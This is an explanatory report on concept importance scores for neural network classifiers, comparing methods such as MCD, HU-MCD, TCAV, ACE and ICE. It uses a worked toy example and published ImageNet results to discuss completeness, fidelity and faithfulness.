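# Concept importance scores: approximating a network versus using its own parameters

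## What a concept importance score is and where approximation enters

A concept importance score measures how much a feature that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "fur", mattered to a neural network's output. These scores are used in concept-based explanation, a branch of explainable AI, which is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many older methods instead explain an image classifier with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to a decision. Some concept-based methods compute the score from the network's own weights. Many others compute it from an approximation, which may be a gradient, a rebuilt version of the network's internal state, or a small model trained to stand in for part of the network.

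*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment that shows why people want such scores. The experimenters used pictures of objects with a caption printed at the bottom, and trained one classifier that depended on the caption and another that depended on the object. They asked 50 people to work out from an explanation which classifier was which. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance, while almost everyone did with concept scores. The test favored concept scores, because the experimenters already knew which two concepts could matter.

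### Activations, heads and concepts

To compute a score, one splits the network at a chosen layer. The part before the split, the encoder h, turns an input x into an activation, the vector of numbers at that layer. The part after it, the head g, turns the activation into outputs, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). A classifier's outputs are logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Many methods split at the last hidden layer because the head there is usually linear. For each class, a linear head multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias.

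A toy classifier with three numbers in its activation is enough to show most of what can go wrong. For one input, the activation is (3, 2, 1). For one class, the weights are (2, 1, −1) with no bias, so the logit is 3·2 + 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 7. Concept A is the first axis of the activation space and concept B is the second. The residual is the part of an activation that the chosen concepts leave out, which here is the 1 on the third axis. The corresponding activation in ResNet-50, an image classifier used in much of this literature, has 2,048 entries.

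Real concepts rarely align with the axes. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) ranks the possible definitions of a concept from narrow to general. The narrowest equates a concept with a single neuron, or axis. The next allows any set of directions at right angles to one another, and the third drops the right-angle requirement. The most general lets a concept be a subspace spanned by several directions, such as a plane. The residual is then everything at right angles to every concept.

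Someone who already has a concept in mind can collect examples with and without it, train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Without such examples, an algorithm has to search for concept directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual search algorithms all solve versions of one problem, which is to write each activation a as approximately u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ. The v's are concept directions that all images share, and the coefficient uᵢ is the amount of concept i in this image. K-means clustering allows each image only one concept, principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles, non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how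 many coefficients can differ from zero. The sum u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ is called the reconstruction, and in the toy example it is (3, 2, 0).

A concept can have a large coefficient without being important to the network's prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. Describing the activation may require a "grass" concept, even if the network could classify the dog just as well without it. Scoring importance is therefore a separate step from finding concepts.

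A score can be local, for a single input, or global, for many inputs and usually a whole class. Global scores can hide differences between inputs. When Fel and colleagues computed local scores for images of lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of them. A different concept, a pile of round yellow objects, was most important in some of the others, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. Local scores can also help explain mistakes. An orange that the network misclassified as a lemon had the same peel texture, and a class-wide ranking could not have linked that texture to that image.

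### Completeness of the scores and completeness of the concepts

"Completeness" has two meanings in this literature, which Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Attribution completeness holds when the importance scores, plus a baseline, sum to the network's output. In the toy example, the baseline is the logit of an all-zero activation, which is 0. The three products 6, 2 and −1 sum to 7, so a method that reports all three satisfies attribution completeness, while one that reports only A and B gives a total of 8 instead of 7.

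Model completeness holds when some function, of any form, could recover the network's output from the concept coefficients alone. Kůr and colleagues measure the shortfall as the lowest root-mean-square error that any such function can reach. Suppose that in the toy example the third entry always equals half the second, as it does in (3, 2, 1). Then the coefficients a and b of the two concepts determine the logit exactly as 2a + ½b. Model completeness therefore holds, even though the scores 6 and 2 add up to 1 more than the logit.

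Yeh and colleagues define an earlier version of the completeness score as the best accuracy above chance that a classifier can achieve from the coefficients, divided by the network's accuracy above chance. Their example is a network that computes the exclusive-or of m independent random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. If all m bits are used as concepts, the score is 1. If any one bit is missing, the others predict the output no better than chance, so the score is 0 even though each of them affects the output.

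### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity error is the gap between the network's output and the output obtained with a reconstruction or a surrogate (a model that replaces all or part of the network). In the toy example, the original head returns a logit of 8 for the reconstruction (3, 2, 0), a fidelity error of 1. Additivity error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the output of the predictor on which the method computed them. Here the scores, 6 and 2, sum to the reconstruction's logit of 8, so the additivity error is zero. Someone who checks only that the scores add up will therefore miss the fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues make the general point that scores computed through a reconstruction describe the reconstructed predictor, whose output may differ from the original's.

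Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. The rule 2a + ½b, for example, has no fidelity error as long as the third entry is half the second. But the network gives B a weight of 1, not ½, and subtracts a quantity that the rule does not contain. On an input with activation (3, 2, 0), where the third entry is not half the second, the network returns 8 and the rule returns 7.

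Training can produce this sort of mismatch unintentionally. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder, a sparse stand-in that predicts a layer's output from its input, on a network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature dedicated to that point, though the original network doesn't treat it specially. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the stand-in replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the behaviour. Both results come from toy models, in which the true mechanism is known, and Olah asks readers to treat his as preliminary. They show that the mismatch can occur, but not how large it usually is in large networks.

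Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" differently, which matters when comparing published numbers. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) measures fidelity by how closely a local surrogate predicts the shifts in concept responses when the input changes, and faithfulness by the correlation between the strength of the change and the size of the shift. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) describe faithfulness as reflecting the model's internal computation, but their formal measure is the average gap between the network's outputs and a surrogate's. In this report's terms, that gap is a fidelity error, though the test is demanding because the surrogate must be simple, use the importance scores, and match every class. All of these measures are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called for a graded notion of faithfulness in *Towards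 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, because a binary one may set a bar that explanations cannot realistically meet.

### The network's parameters or an approximation of it

In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues compared their method, MCD, with earlier ones, including ICE, which factorises activations into directions, and ConceptSHAP, MACE and PACE, which learn concept vectors together with a mapping back to the activations. They wrote that each of these methods has its own importance measure, and that each measure relies on approximations of the original model. By contrast, they described relevance in MCD as "solely based on the original model parameters". MCD splits the activation into concept parts, including the residual, and applies the class weights to each part.

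The contrast between approximating a network and using its own parameters holds for the step from concepts to output. The concepts themselves still come from clustering a sample of activations, in MCD as in other methods, so a different sample could give different concepts. The contrast also holds only when all operations after the chosen layer are linear. For other layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a local linear model, which is again an approximation.

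Methods other than MCD also use the network's own weights. Vielhaben and colleagues note that ICE has a "concept weight" analogous to their relevance, and Kůr and colleagues show that ICE obtains a concept's contribution by multiplying its average coefficient by a number that comes straight from the class weights. ICE's scores do not recover the logit exactly because its reconstruction is imperfect. Gradients, too, come from the original parameters. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a method's scores describe f itself or some nearby function than whether the method uses the weights.

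That nearby function can arise in four ways:

- A gradient gives the slope of the output for a tiny step along a concept, and a method that reads it as the concept's whole effect assumes that the slope stays the same over larger steps.
- A reconstruction goes through the original head without the residual, so the scores describe an activation that the network never produced.
- A trained mapping learns to turn concept coefficients back into activations, and its fitting errors carry over into the scores.
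- A separately trained predictor takes the place of the head or of the whole network, and the scores describe that predictor.

A single score can involve several of these approximations. In the formulation of Fel and colleagues, the gradient score that ACE and ICE use is computed at the reconstruction, so it both relies on a slope and leaves out the residual. Approximation can also enter after scoring. Kumar and Ahuja point out that checking a concept explanation against the network requires a surrogate that combines the concepts into an output. A bad surrogate may then make an exact score look poor, or a flexible one may make a poor score look good.

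### Why approximations persist

One reason is that most of a deep network is nonlinear. Suppose the head in the toy example multiplied the first two entries of the activation, giving 3·2 = 6. Setting either entry to zero would make the output 0, so removing either A or B would lower the output by the full 6. The head has no pair of weights that determines how to divide the 6 between A and B, so any division needs a further rule, and different methods use different rules. This problem is normal in layers below the last.

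A few readable concepts also leave much of the activation unexplained. Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction error at the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, over ten ImageNet classes, and found values from 0.54 to 0.84, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction. Even PCA, which in theory gives the best linear reconstruction for a given number of directions, had errors of 0.54 to 0.73. The effect of this loss on a logit depends on the class weights along the missing directions. In the toy example that weight is −1; if it were 0, the omission would not change the logit.

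Adding concepts shrinks the residual but gives the reader more to take in. For a version of ResNet-50, Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts it took to cover half of a class's weight vector, by squared length. They needed 147 on average with single directions from PCA, and about five with subspaces, each of which had some 44 dimensions. The other option is to keep the residual in the sum, as MCD does. Kumar and Ahuja object that such residuals are uninterpretable and cannot appear in the explanation shown to a user. In the toy example, the exact account of the logit is "6 from A, 2 from B, and −1 from something without a name". Depending on the purpose, a reader may prefer this or a slightly wrong account in which everything has a name. For an audit, the unnamed −1 is useful because it shows how much the named concepts fail to cover.

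Sometimes only the developer has a model's weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an open language model can stand in for one whose interface returns, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely words. The study gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the answer. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers' log-odds and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Part of that gap comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no, and the gap is smaller within each group. These scores measure the importance of sentences rather than concepts, but the same caution applies to a concept score taken from a stand-in model, because two models can give the same answer because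 of different parts of the input.

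## Computing concept relevance from the classifier's own weights

MCD computes exact scores from the class weights using linear algebra. But it first has to find the concepts, which involves several statistical choices.

### Finding the concept subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues mainly applied MCD to image classifiers that end in a convolutional layer, a pooling step that averages over image locations, and a linear head. For each image, the convolutional layer outputs a grid of vectors, one per location. The user picks images from one class or from the whole training set, and the algorithm randomly samples their vectors.

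It then uses sparse subspace clustering to group vectors that lie in the same subspace. K-means clustering is poorly suited to this because it groups vectors that are close together. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) lie on one line but are 9 apart, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) point in different directions and are only 1.4 apart. Sparse subspace clustering relies on the fact that a few vectors from a low-dimensional subspace are enough to rebuild any other vector in it. The algorithm writes every sampled vector as a weighted sum of the others, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Two vectors count as similar if either has a large coefficient in the sum for the other. Spectral clustering then splits the network of similarities into tightly connected groups, which are the clusters. The user can set the number of clusters or let the algorithm infer it from the similarities.

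Vielhaben and colleagues used a noise-tolerant version of the algorithm. They also removed outliers and refitted the coefficients for the remaining vectors. One setting trades sparsity against robustness to noise, and the results barely changed when they varied it from 5 to 50.

For each cluster, PCA finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A heuristic for the cluster's intrinsic dimension determines how many to keep, and the kept directions form a basis for the concept's subspace. The residual is the orthogonal complement, the subspace at right angles to all the concept subspaces. The procedure needs no concept labels or retraining. People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the images in which each one is strongest.

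### Splitting an activation and its logit

The concept bases and the complement together span the whole activation space. Any activation a therefore splits into one part per concept plus a residual part:

a = a₁ + … + aₖ + a⊥

Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concept subspaces overlap, and they never saw a violation in their experiments. A unique split requires the stronger condition that no concept contains a direction that can be formed by combining vectors from the others. Three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only there, but a point in that plane can be written in many ways as a sum of points on them. A handful of concepts with a few dozen dimensions each will rarely have this problem in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional space.

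The relevance of concept i is the dot product of its part with the class weights w, so rᵢ = aᵢ · w. Adding up the relevances gives

r₁ + … + rₖ + r⊥ = (a₁ + … + aₖ + a⊥) · w = a · w = logit − bias.

The derivation uses only the rule that a dot product distributes over a sum.

In the toy classifier, the parts are (3, 0, 0) for A, (0, 2, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for the residual. Their relevances are the products 6, 2 and −1, which sum to the logit of 7. Removing A's part lowers the logit by 6 whether or not B's part is still there. Once the parts are fixed, the order of removal therefore doesn't matter, and no further rule for sharing credit is needed. Kůr and colleagues show more generally that scores of this kind, including MCD's, add up to the logit whenever the parts reconstruct the activation exactly and the head is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

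The same calculation works at each image location before pooling. Suppose the toy activation is the average of the vectors at two locations, (4, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The relevances of A, B and the residual are 8, 4 and 0 at the first location and 4, 0 and −2 at the second, which again average to 6, 2 and −1. Plotting the values by location gives a relevance heatmap for each concept, which Vielhaben and colleagues enlarge to the size of the image. The arithmetic is exact on the grid of activations, but placing the heatmap over the image assumes that each grid cell mostly reflects the patch of image beneath it.

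MCD also produces activation maps, which show the length of a concept's part at each location and so indicate where the concept is present, whether or not it affects the class. Across the ten ImageNet classes that Vielhaben and colleagues studied, the average correlation between these maps and the positive part of the relevance heatmaps was 0.45, so a concept's presence is related to its importance but is not a substitute for it. In one image of a police van, the concepts looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tires. All five raised the logit, and only the residual, which mostly covered the background, lowered it.

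### The weight-based completeness score

The relevances add up however few concepts there are, because the residual absorbs whatever the concepts miss. A user therefore needs a separate measure of how much the named concepts cover. Vielhaben and colleagues obtain one by splitting the class weights in the same way as an activation. If w⊥ is the part of the weights in the residual subspace, the completeness score is

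η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The toy weights (2, 1, −1) have a squared length of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The part that A and B leave uncovered is (0, 0, −1), with a squared length of 1, so the score is 5/6.

The score limits how much relevance the residual can have. The residual part of an activation is orthogonal to every concept, so only w⊥ affects its relevance, whose magnitude is at most ‖a⊥‖ · ‖w‖ · √(1 − η). If the score is 1, the residual never contributes to this class's logit. At 0.5, which Vielhaben and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, w⊥ is still about 71% as long as w.

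The limit also depends on ‖a⊥‖, the size of the residual activation, which the score leaves out. If the third entry of the toy activation rises from 1 to 10, the residual's relevance becomes −10 and the logit falls from 7 to −2, but the score remains 5/6 because the weights have not changed. The score would also be 5/6 if the third entry were zero on every input, even though A and B would then account for the logit fully. Kůr and colleagues call this score geometric and treat it as complementary to their own error measures, which average over a distribution of inputs. Anyone who reports η should also report the residual's relevance on real inputs.

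A high score does not guarantee a useful explanation either. Suppose the only concept is the direction of the class weights, (2, 1, −1). It covers the weights completely, so the score is 1, the concept's relevance is 7 and the residual's is 0. The explanation is then only that the network chose the class because of its evidence for the class.

### Why completeness does not settle the split

Each concept's relevance can change even when the total and the score stay the same. Suppose B changes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), while A remains the first axis. The activation (3, 2, 1) is now one unit of A, two units of the new B and the same residual. The new B's part is (2, 2, 0), with a relevance of 6, and A's relevance drops to 2. This reverses the ranking of A and B but leaves the logit, the residual and the score unchanged.

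| Concept directions | Relevances | Residual | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 6 and 2 | −1 | 7 | 5/6 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 2 and 6 | −1 | 7 | 5/6 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) | 7.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 7 | 5/6 |

A's direction is the same in the first two rows, but its relevance falls from 6 to 2 because the new B also covers part of the first axis. So a concept's relevance depends on the other concepts in the set, and the parts have to be solved for jointly. Projecting the activation separately onto (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) would give relevances of 6 and 7.5, and the total, including the residual, would be 12.5 instead of 7.

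Class-wide scores have the same problem. MCD measures a concept's global relevance by the length of its share of the class weights. With the original A and B, the squared lengths of these shares are 4 and 1, which add up to the 5 that the concepts cover out of a total of 6. With the new B, they are 1 and 2, which add up to only 3. The missing 2 comes from the overlap between the directions, and no rule assigns it to either concept. Vielhaben and colleagues' formula shows that the squared lengths add up to the covered total without this extra term when the subspaces are at right angles.

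Preferring one set of concepts over another requires a justification other than completeness. MCD chooses concepts by how activations cluster, on the view that the clusters reflect structure the network has learned. Another justification would be that people recognise the concepts.

### Coverage on ImageNet

Vielhaben and colleagues compared ways of choosing concepts on ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra and golden retriever, using a ResNet-50 with an improved training recipe, which they call ResNet50v2. For each class they added concepts until the completeness score reached 0.5. The last column below gives the average distance between concept subspaces, which is 0 when they coincide and 1.57 when they are at right angles.

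| Way of finding concepts | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering (MCD) | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
| The same subspaces, rotated to right angles | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 |
| K-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| Single PCA directions | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

MCD finds fewer concepts than PCA, but each is much larger. Multiplying the average number of concepts by their average dimension gives roughly 210 dimensions for MCD and 147 for PCA. MCD therefore shortens the list a person has to read without making the description smaller. This helps only if a person can recognise a 44-dimensional subspace as one thing. Vielhaben and colleagues judged this by looking at example images. They found the k-means concepts very broad and hard to tell apart, and the MCD concepts of medium breadth and easier to distinguish.

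The ambiguity in the toy example also appears in a real network when the MCD subspaces are rotated to right angles. The procedure starts with the subspace that covers the largest share of the class weights, then adds the others one at a time, rotating each to be at right angles to those already chosen. The rotated concepts span the same space as before, so the completeness score is unchanged. But in an image of a golden retriever, four of the five original concepts had notable relevance, while only one of the rotated concepts did. The last row of the toy table uses the same procedure. The direction (1, 1, 0) covers more of the weights than (1, 0, 0), so it goes first and receives 7.5 of the 8 units of relevance.

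The score also varies with how a network was trained. With five concepts for the beach wagon class, it was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for the vision transformer Swin-T, and 0.49 for ResNet50v2, a retrained version of ResNet-50 with the same architecture. The two ResNets had similar accuracies on the ten classes, 0.80 for the original and 0.84 for ResNet50v2. Averaged over those classes, 30 concepts still covered less of ResNet50v2's weights than three concepts covered of the original's.

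Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the retrained network's activation space has a richer structure. They may be right, but the score alone is not enough to establish it. PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most, while η measures where the class weights point. If training moved more of the weights into directions where activations hardly vary, η would fall even though those directions had little effect on the logit. Measuring the residual's relevance on real images would distinguish between the two explanations.

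### The concept-flipping test

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested whether removing highly relevant concepts from an image makes the classifier fail. They removed one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the drop in accuracy. A sharp drop suggests that the classifier relies on the concepts ranked as most relevant.

MCD's concepts are subspaces of activations, so the experimenters first mapped them to image regions. They assigned each location to the concept with the strongest activation there, then averaged that concept's relevance heatmap over its region to set the order of removal. They filled each removed region with an inpainting algorithm and left regions assigned to the residual in place. To compare methods whose regions differ in size, they plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed.

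With single PCA directions and with the rotated subspaces, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed, which fits the finding that one concept holds nearly all the relevance. Among the remaining methods, accuracy fell more steeply with sparse subspace clustering than with k-means or ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments.

The experimenters note that a steep drop can be misleading. The steepest drop would come from a single concept covering the whole object, which would tell the reader no more than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore wanted a sharp drop spread over several concepts, so judging the results is partly subjective. The comparison with ACE was also uneven, because ACE has no scores for individual images. Its concepts had to follow a class-wide order, while MCD's order was fitted to each image.

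Inpainting is more contentious. Vielhaben and colleagues chose it because grey patches create images unlike anything in the training data. They skipped the reverse test, which starts from an almost empty image and restores concepts, because it would need better inpainting than they had. Kumar and Ahuja think deletion tests are unreliable in general. They argue that no one knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and that a nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on the altered image.

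The test checks whether the chosen concepts correspond to image regions that the network depends on. It does not check whether the relevances add up, because the algebra guarantees this. A poor result could come from bad concepts, a loose match between grid cells and image patches, or the inpainting.

### HU-MCD: concepts that people can recognise

MCD's developers did not test whether people understand its concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test and proposes a variant, HU-MCD, which keeps MCD's subspaces and dot products but clusters different inputs. MCD clusters the vectors from a grid of locations, whose cells may cut across objects. HU-MCD first divides each image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts, and then clusters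 the activations of whole segments.

Computing a segment's activation requires running it through the network without the rest of the image. Filling the rest with grey can introduce false cues, and inpainting can restore some of the content meant to be hidden. HU-MCD instead passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards values that depend only on the hidden area. The masking begins after the first convolution, so a thin band around the segment remains visible and preserves its shape. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it, because the edge of a background segment could otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front.

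Grobrügge and colleagues set the number of clusters for each class to the average number of segments per image. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports that, across ten ImageNet classes, this gave between 11 clusters (for airliners) and 20 (for police vans). The completeness scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79.

In the user study, 41 people saw images with one region highlighted and tried to match the region to one of five concepts from the same class, each shown as a set of example images.

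| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

Random choice would give 20% correct matches, so MCD did only moderately better than chance. Participants found half of its concepts recognisable but often described several of them in the same words. Having few concepts is less of an advantage for MCD if readers cannot tell them apart. The study covered only ten classes, all everyday animals and vehicles. A segmentation model trained on human annotations is likely to produce familiar parts for such classes.

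Grobrügge and colleagues also found that one concept for the tailed frog class consisted of human hands, which appears to be a shortcut. A relevance score for this concept would show how much the classifier relies on the hands of people holding frogs.

On 500 validation images, deleting concepts in order of relevance lowered accuracy faster with HU-MCD than with MCD or ACE. When concepts were instead inserted into a fully hidden image, HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller, and in places the two were about level. Part of HU-MCD's advantage may come from how image regions were hidden. HU-MCD was tested with its own masking scheme and MCD with inpainting, and HU-MCD did worse when its developers replaced the masking with a grey fill. On a later benchmark by Kumar and Ahuja, which involves no deletion, HU-MCD ranks above MCD only when both use few concepts.

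When HU-MCD runs a masked segment through the network, the relevances add up exactly to the logit for that segment alone, minus the bias. They therefore explain the prediction for the segment rather than for the original image. The layers before the head are nonlinear, so the logits of the separate segments need not combine into the logit of the whole image. MCD avoids this problem because it splits the activation of the complete image.

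*ConceptScope* (2025), which introduces a method that uses sparse autoencoders, argues that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colors and subtypes. According to the paper, a sparse autoencoder can separate military from commercial aircraft. The criticism is plausible because an outline separates objects and parts more easily than it separates the properties that different objects and parts share. *ConceptScope* also criticizes HU-MCD for having no formal way to relate a concept to a class, but this overlooks the relevance scores that HU-MCD takes from MCD.

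### Limits of the exact sum

Many networks have the linear head that an exact sum needs, including ResNets, Inception models, and transformers such as Swin that average over locations. Even with this head, the sum applies to logits, not probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear and mixes all the classes.

A single logit can also be the wrong quantity to explain when the question is why the network chose one class over another. Suppose the toy network has a second class with weights (2, 0, 0). Concept A adds 6 to both logits, so it doesn't affect which class scores higher, even though it has the highest relevance for the first. Subtracting the second class's weights from the first's gives (0, 1, −1), and the relevances for the difference between the logits are 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for the residual. They sum to 1, the gap between the logits of 7 and 6. A linear head allows this comparison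 for any pair of classes.

The unnamed relevance in the residual matters most when it is large. If the third entry of the toy activation is 10, the class's logit is −2, but a reader shown only A and B would see two reasons in favor of the class. In their deletion and insertion tests, Grobrügge and colleagues excluded segments that aligned mainly with the residual because they assumed these carry little conceptual meaning. But a segment without a recognisable concept can still have a large effect on the logit, which its dot product with the class weights would measure.

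## Scoring concepts with gradients and reconstructed activations

Several methods before MCD also keep the network's original head but use it differently. TCAV and ACE measure the head's slope along a concept, while ICE and CRAFT feed the head reconstructed activations that leave out the residual. The methods then summarise the results in different ways, so scores for the toy classifier's concepts A and B vary considerably between methods.

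### TCAV: the sign of a slope

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user chooses a concept, and TCAV finds its direction with a linear classifier, as described earlier, using random images as the examples without the concept. The concept activation vector v is this direction scaled to length 1.

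For each image of a class, TCAV computes the directional derivative of the class logit along v. With a as the image's activation and g as the head, this is

S = limit of [g(a + εv) − g(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0 = ∇g(a) · v.

S is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation moves toward the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. This original definition takes the derivative at the network's real activation, so it needs no reconstruction and loses no residual. The approximation is to treat a slope as a measure of importance.

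In the toy classifier, the slope is 2 along A and 1 along B for every input, so both concepts score 100% even though A's slope is twice B's. With any linear head, the slope along a given vector is the same for every input, so the TCAV score at the last layer can only be 0% or 100%. A concept that is absent from every image of the class would still score 100% if its slope were positive. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of the slope, and that a user could choose a measure that also uses the magnitude.

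At lower layers the slope varies between images, so the score can take values in between. But a slope can then miss a large effect. For example, if the head returns the smaller of 2 and the activation's first entry, its output at (3, 2, 1) is 2, and removing A would lower it to 0. The slope along A is still zero because a small change to the 3 has no effect, so this image would not count toward A's score.

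The score also depends on the vector the linear classifier learns, which reflects anything that separates the two sets of images. Suppose the example images for A also tend to have a large third entry, and the classifier learns the direction (1, 0, 3) instead of (1, 0, 0). The slope before scaling is then 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, so A's score drops from 100% to 0%.

Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, and test whether the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5 to detect meaningless vectors. In one network, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras at one layer. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. The test cannot detect a bias that all the example images share, because every run would produce a similarly biased vector.

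Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on captioned images, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to see how much it had relied on the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however noisy the captions were, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect which of two strong cues a network uses, but weaker evidence about finer rankings among many concepts.

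They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to put less emphasis on these aneurysms at grade 1. A positive slope was enough to reveal this issue, without an estimate of how much the aneurysms contributed to any grade.

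### ACE: automatic concepts with the same score

TCAV needs someone to choose the concepts, while ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) finds them by clustering. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues described ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) and applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 images for each.

ACE cuts every image into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It stretches each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups the activations with k-means. After removing outliers, it passes the segments in each cluster to TCAV as examples of a concept. ACE uses the TCAV score to measure importance, so it has the same weaknesses as TCAV, although Ghorbani and colleagues say that any other concept score could replace the TCAV score.

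Vielhaben and colleagues point out that automatic segmentation doesn't depend on the network, so a segment need not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit. Resizing and padding segments also distort shapes, discard scale, and produce images unlike those in the training data.

People found ACE's concepts coherent. When about 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts.

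Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance scores on 1,000 validation images. Removing the five concepts with the highest scores made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Showing it only those five recovered about 80% of its original accuracy. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages.

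The rankings also revealed some odd dependencies. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. These results support ACE's selection of top concepts, but they are weaker evidence for the scores themselves, since a concept with twice the TCAV score does not necessarily have twice the effect.

### ICE: contributions from a reconstruction

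Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) keeps the magnitudes. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues proposed it in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). The method is invertible because it can turn concept coefficients back into an activation, so researchers can measure how much information the explanation loses.

ICE usually works on the last convolutional layer. It collects the activations from every location in a set of images and applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This gives a set of non-negative concept directions pⱼ and, at each location, a non-negative coefficient sⱼ for each concept. For a new image, ICE keeps the directions fixed and fits only the coefficients.

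After averaging over locations, the class logit is

logit = s₁(p₁ · w) + … + sₖ(pₖ · w) + u · w + b,

where w is the class's weight vector, u is the average residual and b is the bias. The number pⱼ · w is the concept's weight for the class, and its contribution to one image is this weight times its average coefficient. In the toy classifier, the weights of A and B are 2 and 1, and their coefficients are 3 and 2. Their contributions are therefore 6 and 2, which add up to 8 instead of 7 because ICE leaves out the residual's −1.

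Fel and colleagues and Vielhaben and colleagues both describe ICE as using TCAV for importance. ICE uses TCAV's directional derivative but averages its value over many activations. TCAV instead counts how often the value is positive. At the last layer, the derivative is constant and equals pⱼ · w, so ICE's concept weights come from the network's own parameters.

If ICE also reported u · w, the toy scores would be 6, 2 and −1, as in MCD. Vielhaben and colleagues state in a footnote that their relevance reduces to ICE's local relevance when every concept is a single direction.

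The residuals of the two methods can still differ, because NMF does not allow negative coefficients. For example, if the concept directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the activation is (1, 2, 0), an exact reconstruction needs −1 of the first direction and 2 of the second. With non-negative coefficients, the closest fit is 0 and 1.5, which gives (1.5, 1.5, 0). The reconstructed logit is then 4.5, but the true logit is 4. MCD's residual would be zero, because the activation lies in the plane that the two concepts span.

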